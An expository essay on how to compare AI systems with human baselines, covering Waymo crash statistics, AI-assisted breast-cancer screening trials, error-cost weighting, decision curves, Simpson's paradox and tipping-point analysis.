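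The choice can also change the order of the models. Claude is ahead of Gemini with up to ten solvers, but behind with twenty or fifty. This reversal isn't strong evidence about either model, because the estimates are imprecise. With five solvers, the 90% interval is 1.8 to 9.3 hours for Claude's horizon and 1.8 to 5.0 hours for Gemini's.

The 107 hours shouldn't be taken as a typical solver's working time, because Project Euler's clock starts when a problem is published. Someone who first opens the problem two days later starts with 48 hours already counted. The more people Holmes and Schmitt include, the more of these late starters the average is likely to contain. Using only the fastest person mostly avoids this but compares the model with a different top solver on each problem. Using five people is a sensible compromise, though it probably still underestimates how long a broad group of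 strong solvers would need, and therefore the models' horizons.

People can also submit several answers and learn whether each is right, while most of the models could submit only one. Some of the fastest people may have used AI, since all the problems appeared in 2025 or 2026.

Another finding of the study doesn't depend on the number of solvers. Holmes and Schmitt tested whether the effort a model needs grows faster than human time as problems get harder. They measured effort by the text the model generates, including its failed attempts, and fitted the formula

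machine effort = *a* × (human time)^*b*

The model's effort grows faster than people's if *b* is above 1 and more slowly if it is below 1. For GPT-5.4, *b* is 0.67 with one solver, 0.64 with five and 0.47 with fifty. With five solvers, a problem that takes people ten times as long takes the model about 4.4 times as much text. *b* is below 1 for all three models at every number of solvers tested. The fit covers only problems that a model solved at least half the time, so it doesn't show whether the models' effort would still grow more slowly than people's on problems they usually fail.

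### Which drivers Waymo has to beat

Waymo's headline figure, an 82% reduction in injury crashes, compares its cars with all human drivers in the areas where it operates, including drunk, tired and distracted ones. Waymo says this measures its effect on the status quo. The comparison is right for a city that wants to know what would happen if driverless cars replaced a cross-section of its traffic.

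The average driver is a less suitable benchmark for other decisions. A passenger choosing between Waymo and Uber needs a comparison with ride-hail drivers, and a sober, careful car owner needs one with sober, careful drivers. Even the city may need a different average if Waymo's trips mostly replace ride-hail trips. If they replace drives home from bars, the average driver may be safer than the drivers Waymo replaces.

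Waymo tests collision avoidance against a model of a driver who is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict" (*NIEON*), meaning sober and already looking at the danger when it develops. Real people aren't always in that state, so the model is a demanding standard, closer to a person at their best than to any group of actual drivers.

Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive driving because nobody records how many miles people drive that way. Police reports contain some information about drunk drivers in crashes, but calculating a rate also requires the miles they drove. Waymo says no public records cover both crashes and miles for ride-hail and taxi drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

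The available figures still allow a rough check. Suppose drunk drivers account for a share *c* of the human vehicles in injury crashes and a share *m* of the miles. The rate for everyone else is then

average rate × (1 − *c*) / (1 − *m*)

The unknown *m* can't be negative, so the sober rate is at least (1 − *c*) times the average. Waymo's injury crash rate is about 18% of the human average. Sober drivers could match it only if drunk drivers accounted for at least 82% of the human vehicles in injury crashes, which is very unlikely. Excluding drunk drivers would therefore shrink Waymo's lead but almost certainly not reverse it.

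The check is less decisive for attentive drivers, because many more crashes involve someone who was tired or looking away. But people also drive many miles while tired or distracted. If drivers were impaired or inattentive for half their miles, those miles would have to produce about 91% of the crashes for the crash rate over the remaining miles to match Waymo's. That may be unlikely, but ruling it out would require better data on attention.

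Newer cars are easier to study because insurers know the age of the vehicles they cover. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. It used one benchmark for all vehicles and another for cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which tend to have better safety features.

| Type of claim | Waymo against all vehicles | Waymo against the newest cars |
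|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 88% fewer | 86% fewer |
| Bodily injury | 92% fewer | 90% fewer |

Waymo's rate of injury claims is 8% of the rate for all human-driven vehicles and 10% of the rate for the newest ones, so the newest cars' rate is about 20% lower than average (8/10 is 0.8). Their rate of property damage claims is about 14% lower. Newer cars are a harder benchmark, but using them reduces Waymo's lead only slightly. Part of the newer cars' advantage over the average may come from the people who buy them rather than from the cars.

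### A representative sample of educated adults

Burnell and colleagues propose using the same reference population for their percentiles on all ten mental faculties. It would be a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to an American high-school degree. They want a wide range of people but also want to measure abilities that usually develop fully in adulthood and through education.

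Testing a representative sample would be much better than testing a few colleagues or whoever signs up online, and it would stop developers from choosing a different kind of person for each test. But such a sample contains very few specialists. A sample of 1,000 adults would have ten people in its top 1%, and probably no radiologists. An AI system could beat 99% of the sample at interpreting images and still be much worse than a radiologist at reading scans. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability. They don't present the percentiles as a substitute for trials on the job, so this objection applies only if others use them that way.

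Few people would be above the median on all ten faculties in the profile, so a system that meets this standard is not equivalent to an average person. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would meet it (0.5¹⁰). The true share would be higher, because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, but it would still be well below half. Requiring an AI system to reach the median on every faculty is a reasonable test of whether it has serious gaps, but it is much stricter than asking whether the system is as capable as a typical adult.

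### Scales for the world population

Romero and colleagues want their rarity levels to compare AI with everyone in the world. If a share *p* of the world's people would get a question right, its level is

*L* = −log_*B*(*p*)

With a base *B* of 10, a question that one person in 1,000 can answer is at level 3. A scale like this could put many tests in the same unit and would let evaluators describe an AI system's ability without choosing a new human group each time.

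No one has given these questions to a representative sample of the world's population. Romero and colleagues start with results from existing tests, such as the PISA exams for 15-year-olds. They give a language model a question, the share of people who answered it correctly and a description of those people. The model then estimates how the whole world would do on that question, allowing for differences in age, schooling, language and health, and for how much adults forget after they leave school.

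To check this method, they gave language models the results of one subgroup, such as the younger participants, and asked them to estimate the results of everyone who took the same test. On ICAR, a set of reasoning questions, the estimates were off by only 3 to 4 percentage points on average. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points, and their correlation with the true results was about 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroup's own results had a correlation of about 0.83, so they ranked the TIMSS questions by difficulty more accurately than the models' estimates did.

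Even the smaller errors would matter for rare abilities, because the scale is logarithmic. If one person in 1,000 can answer a question and the estimate is one percentage point too high, the question drops from level 3 to about level 2. An AI system that answers it would then seem to match one person in 91 rather than one in 1,000. The scale is therefore least reliable for judging whether AI has surpassed almost everyone, which is what people would most want to use it for.

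The levels also need different bases for different abilities. Romero and colleagues estimate a base of about 5 for knowledge and 32 for handling large volumes of material. By these estimates, about 1 person in 130 can answer a level-3 question that tests knowledge, but only 1 in 33,000 can answer one that tests volume. Without correcting for this difference, two systems that both reach "level 3" could rank very differently among people.

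Romero and colleagues acknowledge that language models are biased toward Western and English-speaking people, and they report larger errors for more culturally distant groups. The estimates could therefore be least accurate for the people existing tests already leave out. Testing a sample of people from many countries, even on a few hundred questions, would show how far the estimates can be trusted.

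## What different errors cost

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 women who attend a screening clinic have breast cancer. One reader clears everyone and misses all 100 cancers. Another finds all 100 but also calls back 100 healthy women for more tests. Both readers are right 99% of the time, even though the first is useless and the second is better than any real radiologist.

The overall error rate adds together two kinds of error, which hides the difference in the harm they do. The *miss rate* is the share of ill people whom a reader wrongly clears, or 1 minus the sensitivity. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of healthy people whom the reader wrongly flags, or 1 minus the specificity. A missed cancer can be fatal, while a false alarm usually leads to a few anxious weeks, another scan and perhaps a biopsy.

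### The expected cost of errors

If *p* is the prevalence, meaning the share of the people tested who have the condition, the expected cost of errors per person is

*p* × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − *p*) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

Take an invented AI system with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 85%, and a doctor with 85% and 92%. The AI misses fewer ill people and the doctor alarms fewer healthy ones. Among 10,000 people, they make these errors:

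| | AI | Doctor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses at 1% prevalence | 5 | 15 | AI has 10 fewer |
| False alarms at 1% prevalence | 1,485 | 792 | AI has 693 more |
| Misses at 20% prevalence | 100 | 300 | AI has 200 fewer |
| False alarms at 20% prevalence | 1,200 | 640 | AI has 560 more |

At 1% prevalence, the AI is better only if a miss is more than about 69 times as bad as a false alarm (693/10). At 20%, the threshold drops to 2.8 times (560/200). A health service could therefore reject this AI for screening the general public and still want it in a clinic for people with symptoms.

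The formula assumes that costs add up, with the thousandth false alarm costing as much as the first, which isn't always true. At 1% prevalence, the AI flags 1,580 people and the doctor flags 877. If the hospital can follow up only 1,000, some of the ill people the AI flagged will wait behind healthy ones, so the extra false alarms will cost more than the formula predicts.

### The cost ratio inside an accuracy score

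At 1% prevalence, the doctor is more accurate than the AI, by 91.9% to 85.1%. But the AI scores higher, by 90% to 88.5%, on the average of sensitivity and specificity, often called *balanced accuracy*.

The two measures disagree because they weigh misses against false alarms differently. Accuracy counts them equally, a ratio of 1, which is far below the 69 that the AI needs to come out ahead. Balanced accuracy gives the ill and the healthy equal weight as groups. With 99 healthy people for every ill one, a miss therefore lowers the score as much as 99 false alarms do, which is above the 69 needed. An evaluator who reports either score has chosen one of these ratios, perhaps without noticing.

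The mix of people in the test set can also change whether the AI or the humans score higher. If half of the people are ill, plain accuracy equals balanced accuracy and the AI scores higher, although neither side has changed. A test set with no healthy patients, like the journal cases in Microsoft's study, can't measure false alarms.

### Moving the operating point

Screening software usually gives each case a score and flags those above a threshold. The invented AI's 95% sensitivity and 85% specificity describe its performance at one threshold, or operating point. Suppose its scores for ill people and for healthy people follow two bell curves of the same width. Raising the threshold until specificity reaches 92%, the doctor's level, would then leave a sensitivity of about 90%, compared with the doctor's 85%. At that threshold the AI raises as many false alarms as the doctor and misses fewer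 ill people, so it is better at any prevalence, whatever the relative harm of misses and false alarms.

The 69 false alarms therefore depend on the setting as much as on the system. Evaluators who compare an AI system and a doctor at different operating points should also test the AI at the doctor's operating point.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a real trade of this kind, from a test of Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from England's National Health Service. The system had a higher sensitivity than the first radiologist to read each scan (54.1% compared with 43.7%) but a slightly lower specificity (94.3% compared with 95.2%). Both sensitivities look poor partly because the researchers followed the women for 39 months, so cancers that were hard or impossible to see on the scan had time to appear.

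The AI found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women and the first reader found 7.54. Together with the sensitivities, these rates imply that about 17 women per 1,000 had cancer. At that rate, the AI would find about 1.8 more cancers per 1,000 women and raise about 9 more false alarms, so it is better if a missed cancer is worse than about five false alarms. Many people would accept that trade-off. Among women at their first screening, the AI found 8.8% more cancers with 39.3% fewer recalls, so no trade-off was needed.

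An earlier Swedish study found the opposite trade-off. According to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, AI reading alone found 246 cancers and two radiologists found 250, but the AI produced 768 false alarms per 100,000 women, compared with 1,382 for the radiologists. The four extra misses equal roughly 7 per 100,000, so the AI is better unless a missed cancer is more than about 80 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is very rough, because chance could easily explain a difference of four cancers and the study counted only cancers that at least one reader had flagged.

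Researchers often try to avoid choosing a threshold by using the *area under the curve*, or AUC. This is the probability that a system gives a randomly chosen ill person a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review in which AI had an AUC of 0.87 and radiologists 0.81 in laboratory reading studies of standard mammograms. AI did about as well as radiologists had when they made decisions in actual screening programmes.

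AUC measures how well a system ranks people, which is useful to its developers, but the threshold also affects patients. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine dividing all of a cancer model's predicted risks by ten. The ranking and the AUC stay the same, but a man with a 40% risk would be told it is 4% and decline a biopsy. A milder problem arose when 12 sites tested Google's system on current scans without letting it affect care. The scans differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to reset the threshold.

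### Decision curves

Since people disagree about what a miss costs, an evaluator can calculate the result for a whole range of answers. The standard method is *decision-curve analysis*, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in *Decision curve analysis* (2006) because the usual measures of accuracy ignore clinical consequences. It gives each test a *net benefit*:

sensitivity × *p* − (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*) × *w*

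Here *w* is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. Net benefit is measured in correctly identified ill people, so a net benefit of 0.07 is as good as finding 7 ill people per 100 with no false alarms. It equals *p* minus the ratio of the expected cost to the cost of a miss, so net benefit and expected cost rank tests in the same order from best to worst.

Doctors rarely think in terms of *w*, so the method calculates it from a *threshold probability*, the lowest risk at which someone would want to act. Vickers and colleagues use the example of a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer, which is a threshold of 10%. Nine of the ten biopsies are unnecessary, so the doctor treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, and *w* is 1/9.

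A decision curve plots a test's net benefit against the threshold, alongside the net benefit of acting on everyone or on no one without testing. The table makes the same comparison for the invented AI and doctor, showing net benefit per 10,000 people at 1% prevalence.

| A miss costs as much as | AI | Doctor | Flag everyone | Flag no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 false alarms | −202 | −73 | −1,880 | 0 |
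| 20 false alarms | 21 | 45 | −395 | 0 |
| 100 false alarms | 80 | 77 | 1 | 0 |
| 2,000 false alarms | 94 | 85 | 95 | 0 |

If a miss is as bad as fewer than about 9 false alarms, it is best not to screen. The doctor is the best choice between about 9 and 69, and the AI is the best between 69 and about 1,700. Above that, it is best to send everyone straight to the follow-up test. Comparing only the AI and the doctor would produce a winner in all four rows, including the first, where both do more harm than good.

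Only the part of the curve that covers reasonable thresholds matters in practice. For prostate biopsies, Vickers and colleagues stop at a threshold of 20%, because they think it unreasonable to require a higher risk before accepting a biopsy. In their invented data, a prediction model beats the other strategies at every threshold above 2% or 3%. At 10%, using the model is equivalent to avoiding about 40 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men without missing a dangerous cancer. If one option is best across the whole reasonable range, people can agree to choose it even if they differ on exactly how bad a miss is.

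### The MASAI breast-screening trial

In MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial, one group of women had standard double reading. In the other, AI sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and it marked suspicious areas for them.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reports the final results, which cover *interval cancers*, meaning cancers that screening missed and that were found before the next round or within two years. The counts below also draw on ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

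| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity rose without a loss of specificity, so there seems to be no trade-off. Radiologists recalled 1,110 women in the AI group and 1,027 in the other group. Of these recalls, 772 and 765 were false alarms, so the AI group had 76 more cancers detected and seven more false alarms. ecancer reports false-alarm rates of 1.5% and 1.4%, but the rates were almost identical before rounding.

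However, some of the gain in sensitivity may not benefit patients. The trial assigned women to the groups at random, so both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Screening with AI found 76 more, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards, so most of the additional cancers probably would not have surfaced within two years. Some would have turned up at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused any harm. Finding such cancers is called *overdiagnosis*, and treating them harms patients without any benefit.

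Sensitivity counts both kinds of detection as correct. If the AI group had contained only as many cancers as the other group, its 82 interval cancers would imply a sensitivity of about 77%, and the gain would be about 3 points instead of nearly 7. As Sánchez points out, the trial wasn't designed to measure overdiagnosis, so the harm caused by detections counted as correct remains unknown.

The interval cancers are better evidence of harm avoided. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. Gommers and colleagues had designed the trial to rule out an increase of 20% or more, which it narrowly did, but it doesn't establish a decrease. The AI group had fewer interval cancers that were larger than 2 centimetres or had spread into nearby tissue (38 compared with 48), and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 compared with 59). With such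 small numbers, these differences could be due to chance, so the title of ecancer's article is too confident.

Vickers and colleagues argue that when two options are both reasonable, the rational choice is the one with the better expected result, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. Someone hurrying home should take the bus that averages 30 minutes over the one that averages 35. By that reasoning, MASAI supports adopting AI-assisted screening in similar programmes, especially because AI saves radiologists' time. The claim that AI prevents interval cancers still needs more evidence. The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were fairly experienced. England has just started a trial of nearly 700,000 women, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

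### NOHARM and the harm of leaving something out

A doctor's plan may contain a dozen tests, drugs and warnings, and each can be helpful, pointless or dangerous. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test around the severity of mistakes in such plans. They started with 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists about real patients, and listed 4,249 things a doctor might do in response. Three physicians rated each action for how far its benefits outweighed its harms, and for how serious it would be to do the wrong thing or omit the right one.

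In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma turned blue and had unstable blood pressure after an infusion of a cancer drug, but wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 gave a stronger answer, which was to cancel the next dose and refer her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a weaker one, which was to go ahead with the next infusion more slowly and with protective drugs. On many tests of medical knowledge, the weaker answer would count as one wrong answer among hundreds.

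In the July 2026 version of the study, an AI system's advice could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. A plan that only reassured every patient could cause severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order an essential test, so a system that says little is not necessarily safe.

An earlier version of the study showed that a prompt can shift an advice-giving model's operating point. One prompt instructed models to avoid harm at all costs and usually give no more than five recommendations, and another to maximize benefit and minimize harm. GPT-5, which was already sparing with advice, became safer when it recommended more, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which recommended freely, became less safe.

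General test scores are a poor guide to severe errors among the best models. Scores on other benchmarks typically explained about half of the variation in severe error rates across all the models (a median R² of 0.53), but only about a tenth among the better-performing half (0.09).

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized study with 101 American generalist physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases, two with conventional resources only, two with GPT-5.4, and two with anything they liked, including other AI products. The score combined *precision*, the share of recommended actions that were appropriate, with *recall*, the share of appropriate actions that the plan included. Both gave more weight to actions with more at stake:

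F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Physicians did significantly better with AI than without it, but scored well below the leading models working alone. They exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with GPT-5.4 per case and often left out its good advice. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than GPT-5.4.

The scoring probably favours the models somewhat. Longer answers had better recall, and a busy doctor may not write down a routine warning they would give in person, much as doctors in Goh's trial may have skipped explanations. Wu and colleagues also used language models to generate the list of possible actions, so the list could omit a sensible action that only a doctor would think of. When they penalized long answers, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but that doesn't show whether the gap between models and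 doctors would stay the same. They say the harm rates describe these selected cases and shouldn't be read as rates of actual injury to patients.

### Code and driving

Some software errors do less damage than others, partly because they are easy to see. If a new feature crashes as soon as someone opens it, a programmer can fix it the same afternoon. A security flaw can pass every test, reach customers and stay there until an attacker finds it. A benchmark based on automatic tests counts the crash as a failure and the code with the hidden flaw as a success.

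Suppose a programmer and an AI system each write 100 changes to a program. Twenty of the programmer's changes visibly fail and one contains a hidden security flaw. The AI has ten visible failures and three hidden flaws. In tests, 90% of the AI's changes pass, compared with 80% of the programmer's. But the AI has ten fewer visible failures and two more flaws, so its work is better only if a flaw costs less than five visible failures. If a visible failure costs $100 and a flaw costs $10,000, the programmer's errors cost $12,000 and the AI's cost $31,000. The AI's errors would cost less if it also introduced fewer flaws than the programmer, but checking that requires a security review of the changes that passed.

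Driving has a similar problem, because a count of all crashes gives a scraped bumper the same weight as a death. If human drivers had 400 scrapes, 20 injury crashes and one fatal crash over some distance, and a driverless fleet had 300, 10 and two over the same distance, the fleet would have 26% fewer crashes. But if an injury crash is as bad as 20 scrapes, the fleet would do more harm as long as a fatal crash is worse than 300 scrapes, and hardly anyone would dispute that it is.

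Waymo's published rates avoid this problem by separating crashes by severity, and its lead is largest for serious injuries. Combining crashes into one severity-weighted total would create a different problem. The most harmful events are usually the rarest, so the weighting tends to give the most influence to the least certain count. In the invented example, the result depends almost entirely on one extra fatal crash, which could be bad luck.

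### Who should set the weights?

A cost ratio depends partly on facts that researchers can measure. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that prevents one heart attack in ten and causes a serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. If the two events are equally bad, only people with a heart-attack risk above 10% should take the drug, because below that it causes more harm than it prevents. If the drug prevented one heart attack in five, the threshold would fall to 5%. But whether a heart attack and the side effect are equally bad is for the person at risk to judge.

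Patients differ in how high a risk of cancer they think justifies a biopsy. A father of young children may want one at a very low risk, while an older man who dislikes invasive procedures may refuse one at a much higher risk. When a doctor and a patient decide together, they can use that patient's own threshold. A national screening programme has to set one threshold for everybody. False alarms harm many healthy people and misses harm a few ill ones, so any threshold favours some people over others. A public body that answers to both groups is better placed to set it than the company that sells the software.

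*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* suggests asking about common medical practice, which is quicker. If doctors routinely do ten biopsies to find one cancer, that implies a ratio between the harm of missing a cancer and the harm of an unnecessary biopsy. This ratio is a good starting point because it comes from people who have seen both kinds of error. But practice can also reflect fear of lawsuits or the money a clinic earns from biopsies, and neither should influence how an evaluator scores an AI system.

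NOHARM gives a mild error a weight of 1, a moderate one 8 and a severe one 24, so three moderate errors weigh as much as one severe error. Wu and colleagues tried many combinations and picked the lowest weights at which small changes barely affected the ranking of the models. A reader who prefers slightly different weights will therefore usually get almost the same ranking, which makes it more trustworthy. But this stability doesn't show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one, and a patient left permanently disabled might put the number far higher.

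Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard*, which ranks AI models on deciding which patients need urgent care, penalizes a model 7 points for each seriously ill patient it fails to send on for a serious reason. Seven may be too low, but anyone can see the number and dispute it. A plain accuracy score implicitly counts every error as 1 point, which readers have to work out for themselves.

### Can a catastrophe be averaged with small errors?

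The expected-cost formula treats a rare disaster like any other error. If a death counts as much as 10,000 small errors, one death in 10,000 cases adds the equivalent of one small error per case to the average. Some people find this repugnant and would reject any system that causes more deaths, whatever else it does.

Taken literally, that rule would reject a system that prevented thousands of serious injuries if it raised the risk of a single death by one in a billion. Yet people accept small risks of death for benefits much smaller than that whenever they drive to a restaurant. The objection to averaging is more persuasive when it concerns what evaluators can measure.

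A test of ordinary size usually contains no catastrophic errors, so an average over its cases counts their harm as zero. But when an error doesn't occur in *n* independent cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, or 0.3% after 1,000 cases. If a fatal error does as much harm as 10,000 small ones, that rate would add the harm of up to 30 small errors per case, more than all the errors the test recorded. If two systems differ by a few points on such a test, including fatal errors might reverse their ranking.

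AI systems can also fail together. Suppose each of 1,000 clinics has a doctor with a one-in-1,000 chance per year of adopting some dangerous practice. On average, one doctor a year will adopt it, and colleagues elsewhere may notice. If all 1,000 clinics instead use the same model, and each year there is a one-in-1,000 chance that an update introduces the practice, the average is still one clinic a year. But the failure would affect every clinic at once, leaving no unaffected clinic for comparison and perhaps too few hospital beds for the patients. A thousand simultaneous failures can do far more than a thousand times the harm of one, which a measure of harm per case can't capture.

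Averaging is reasonable for errors that are independent and common enough to count, such as false alarms in screening. An evaluator can leave rarer, more serious errors out of the average and report the number observed and the highest rate consistent with the data. A hospital can then decide whether it would accept the worst of those rates before it looks at whether the AI or the humans scored higher.

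## When a change of unit reverses the result

Many of the disputed choices in comparisons between AI and humans can't change which side comes out ahead. Simple algebra often shows which choices could change the result, before anyone reruns a test.

### Conversions that apply to both sides

Multiplying the AI's result and the human baseline by the same positive number never reverses the comparison, because the lower result stays lower. Teoh and colleagues found 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo's driverless cars and 4.06 for people. Per million kilometres, the rates are 0.80 and 2.52, and Waymo's is still 68% lower.

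Other conversions are just as harmless if they treat both results alike and never put a worse result ahead of a better one. Measuring miles per crash instead of crashes per mile makes the higher number better, but Waymo still leads human drivers, with 781,000 miles to their 246,000. A coarse scale such as pass or fail can turn a lead into a tie but can't reverse it.

This holds for two final results, but not always for averages of converted results. Suppose an AI system takes 4 hours on each of two tasks, while a person takes 1 hour on one and 9 hours on the other. The AI is faster by the ordinary average (4 hours against 5), but the person is faster by the geometric mean (3 hours against 4), which in effect averages the logarithms of the times.

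### Corrections to one side

A correction that multiplies only the AI's rate by *c* reverses the result if

*a* × *c* > *h*, which means *c* > *h*/*a*

Dividing the human rate by *c* has the same effect. For Waymo, *h*/*a* is 4.06/1.28, or about 3.2. Counting all 372 reported collisions involving Waymo's driverless cars, instead of only the 64 police-reportable ones, multiplies its rate by 5.8, which is enough to reverse the result. Removing the underreporting correction from Waymo's own injury figures divides the human rate by only about 1.5, which is too little to reverse that result, since a reversal would take a factor of 5.6.

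Corrections in the same direction multiply. A single correction by a factor of 1.5 would cut a threefold lead to twofold, but three such corrections would reverse it, because 1.5³ is about 3.4. An evaluator who tests each correction separately can therefore miss a reversal.

A correction that adds points to the lower score reverses the result only if it exceeds the difference between the two scores, whatever their ratio. In Microsoft's study, reference works raised the doctors' score by 14 points, but a reversal would have taken more than 61.

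A small error in mileage can reverse a near tie. In Austin, Waymo had 3.60 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 3.48. The difference is 3.6% before rounding, which IIHS reports as 4% and the study itself as 3%. If the highway statistics overstated human mileage in Austin by 4%, Waymo would be ahead. Errors of that size are quite possible. The recorded human mileage fell by 18% in Phoenix in 2024 and rose by 29% in San Francisco, and Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in how states report it. Chance matters even more in Austin, since Waymo's two crashes there are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.4 to 13 per million miles.

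### The same change of task mix for both sides

If *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the shares of each kind of task, and *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on are the AI's leads on them, its overall lead is

*s*₁*d*₁ + *s*₂*d*₂ + …

If every *d* is positive, the AI leads overall whatever the shares are. Changing the task mix for both sides can therefore reverse the result only if the AI leads on some kinds of task and trails on others. With two kinds, as in the exam on prenatal diagnosis, an AI that leads by *d* on the first and trails by *t* on the second falls behind overall once the second kind's share exceeds *d*/(*d* + *t*).

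For example, Waymo's crash rate is higher than people's in Austin, by 0.12 crashes per million miles, and lower everywhere else, by the least in San Francisco (0.84). Even if all the remaining miles were in San Francisco, people would have the lower overall rate only if Austin accounted for nearly nine tenths of the total miles (0.84/0.96). Austin accounted for 1% of Waymo's miles and 4% of people's.

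### Simpson's paradox

So far, the AI and the humans have had the same mix of tasks. If the mixes differ, the pooled figures can favour the side that does worse on every kind of task, an effect called Simpson's paradox. In this invented example, the AI drives mostly on highways and people drive mostly in cities.

| | AI | People |
|---|---|---|
| Highway miles | 90 million | 30 million |
| Highway crashes per million miles | 1.1 | 1.0 |
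| City miles | 10 million | 70 million |
| City crashes per million miles | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Total crashes | 143 | 310 |
| All crashes per million miles | 1.43 | 3.10 |

The AI's pooled rate is 54% lower, but it crashes 10% more often than people on both kinds of road. To see how this happens, calculate what people's rate would be with the AI's mix of roads: 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 4.0 = 1.30. The pooled gap then splits into two parts:

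3.10 − 1.43 = (3.10 − 1.30) + (1.30 − 1.43) = 1.80 − 0.13

The easier roads give the AI an advantage of 1.80, and its worse driving reduces that advantage by 0.13. The paradox occurs when the two effects have opposite signs and the effect of the road mix is larger. Here the AI could crash almost 2.4 times as often as people on each road (3.10/1.30) and still look safer overall.

In this example, city driving is four times as risky as highway driving for people. If people and the AI drove equally well, a difference in road mix could make the people's pooled rate at most four times the AI's.

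Comparing driverless cars with human drivers on each kind of road separately, or on the same mix of roads, corrects for differences in where they drive. But it also leaves out any safety that a driverless car gains by choosing easier roads.

Waymo's mix of cities doesn't explain its lower crash rate in the Institute's study. At the human rate for each city, people would have had about 192 police-reported crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles. Waymo had 64, or 67% fewer, which is almost the same as the 68% in the pooled comparison. Differences within each city, such as the choice of streets, could still explain some of the gap.

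### Budgets and error costs

A different time limit or spending limit can reverse a result only if the two sides' performance curves cross. Suppose an AI system scores 40 points after one hour and gains 5 each time the hours double, while people score 10 after one hour and gain 15 per doubling. After *x* doublings, the scores are equal when

40 + 5*x* = 10 + 15*x*

This gives *x* = 3, or eight hours. The AI leads by 20 points at two hours and trails by 20 at 32 hours. The AI agents and human experts in METR's RE-Bench followed roughly this pattern. If one side's score is always higher, that side wins at every shared time limit.

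A crossing point can move quickly. If a new model starts at 60 points instead of 40 and improves at the same rate, the curves cross at 32 hours instead of eight. Evaluators should therefore say which model a crossing point belongs to. The crossing point matters only if someone would use time budgets on both sides of it.

The weights given to errors work the same way, but the curves are straight lines because each side's weighted error total rises steadily with the weight given to a miss. Two such lines cross at most once. For the invented screening AI and doctor at 1% prevalence, they cross where a miss counts as much as about 69 false alarms.

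If the AI has fewer misses and fewer false alarms than humans, no sensible weighting of the two errors reverses the result. If it has more of one and fewer of the other, some weighting always reverses it, and people have to decide whether that weighting is reasonable.

### Finding the tipping point

Given these conditions, a reader can test any published comparison by changing an uncertain assumption until the other side comes out ahead, then asking whether the value at that point is believable. Statisticians call this a *tipping-point analysis*. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* explains that the analysis starts from the uncorrected estimate and looks for the values at which the effect could change sign.

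Waymo's result depends on an uncertain assumption about the share of its reports that describe police-reportable crashes. At the human rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles, people would have 203 crashes over 50 million miles. Waymo's rate would be higher than that if more than 203 of its 372 reports, or about 55%, qualified. Teoh and colleagues put the share at 17%, and only about a quarter of the crashes in their whole sample showed signs of police involvement. A share above 55% is hard to believe, so this part of the result is secure.

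The estimate usually stops being statistically significant well before it reverses. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* describes a simulated medical study in which some patients never returned their questionnaires. The confidence interval included zero once the missing treated patients were assumed to be about 4.7 points worse than predicted, and the estimated benefit disappeared at 7.2 points. The patients who didn't respond seemed to differ from the others by 4 to 6 points, so a difference of 7.2 was barely plausible. For Waymo, the estimate stops being significant at a factor of 2.5 and reverses at 3.2.

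A harder case is a factor that nobody measured. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, introduced the *E-value* for this purpose. If one group's risk is *R* times the other's, then

E-value = *R* + √(*R* × (*R* − 1))

To explain the gap completely, a hidden factor linked equally strongly to the outcome and the choice of group would have to multiply the likelihood of both by at least the E-value. In one example, babies fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of a respiratory infection as babies who were only breastfed. The E-value is 7.2, so a factor such as smoking would have to be very strongly related to both feeding and death to explain the whole gap.

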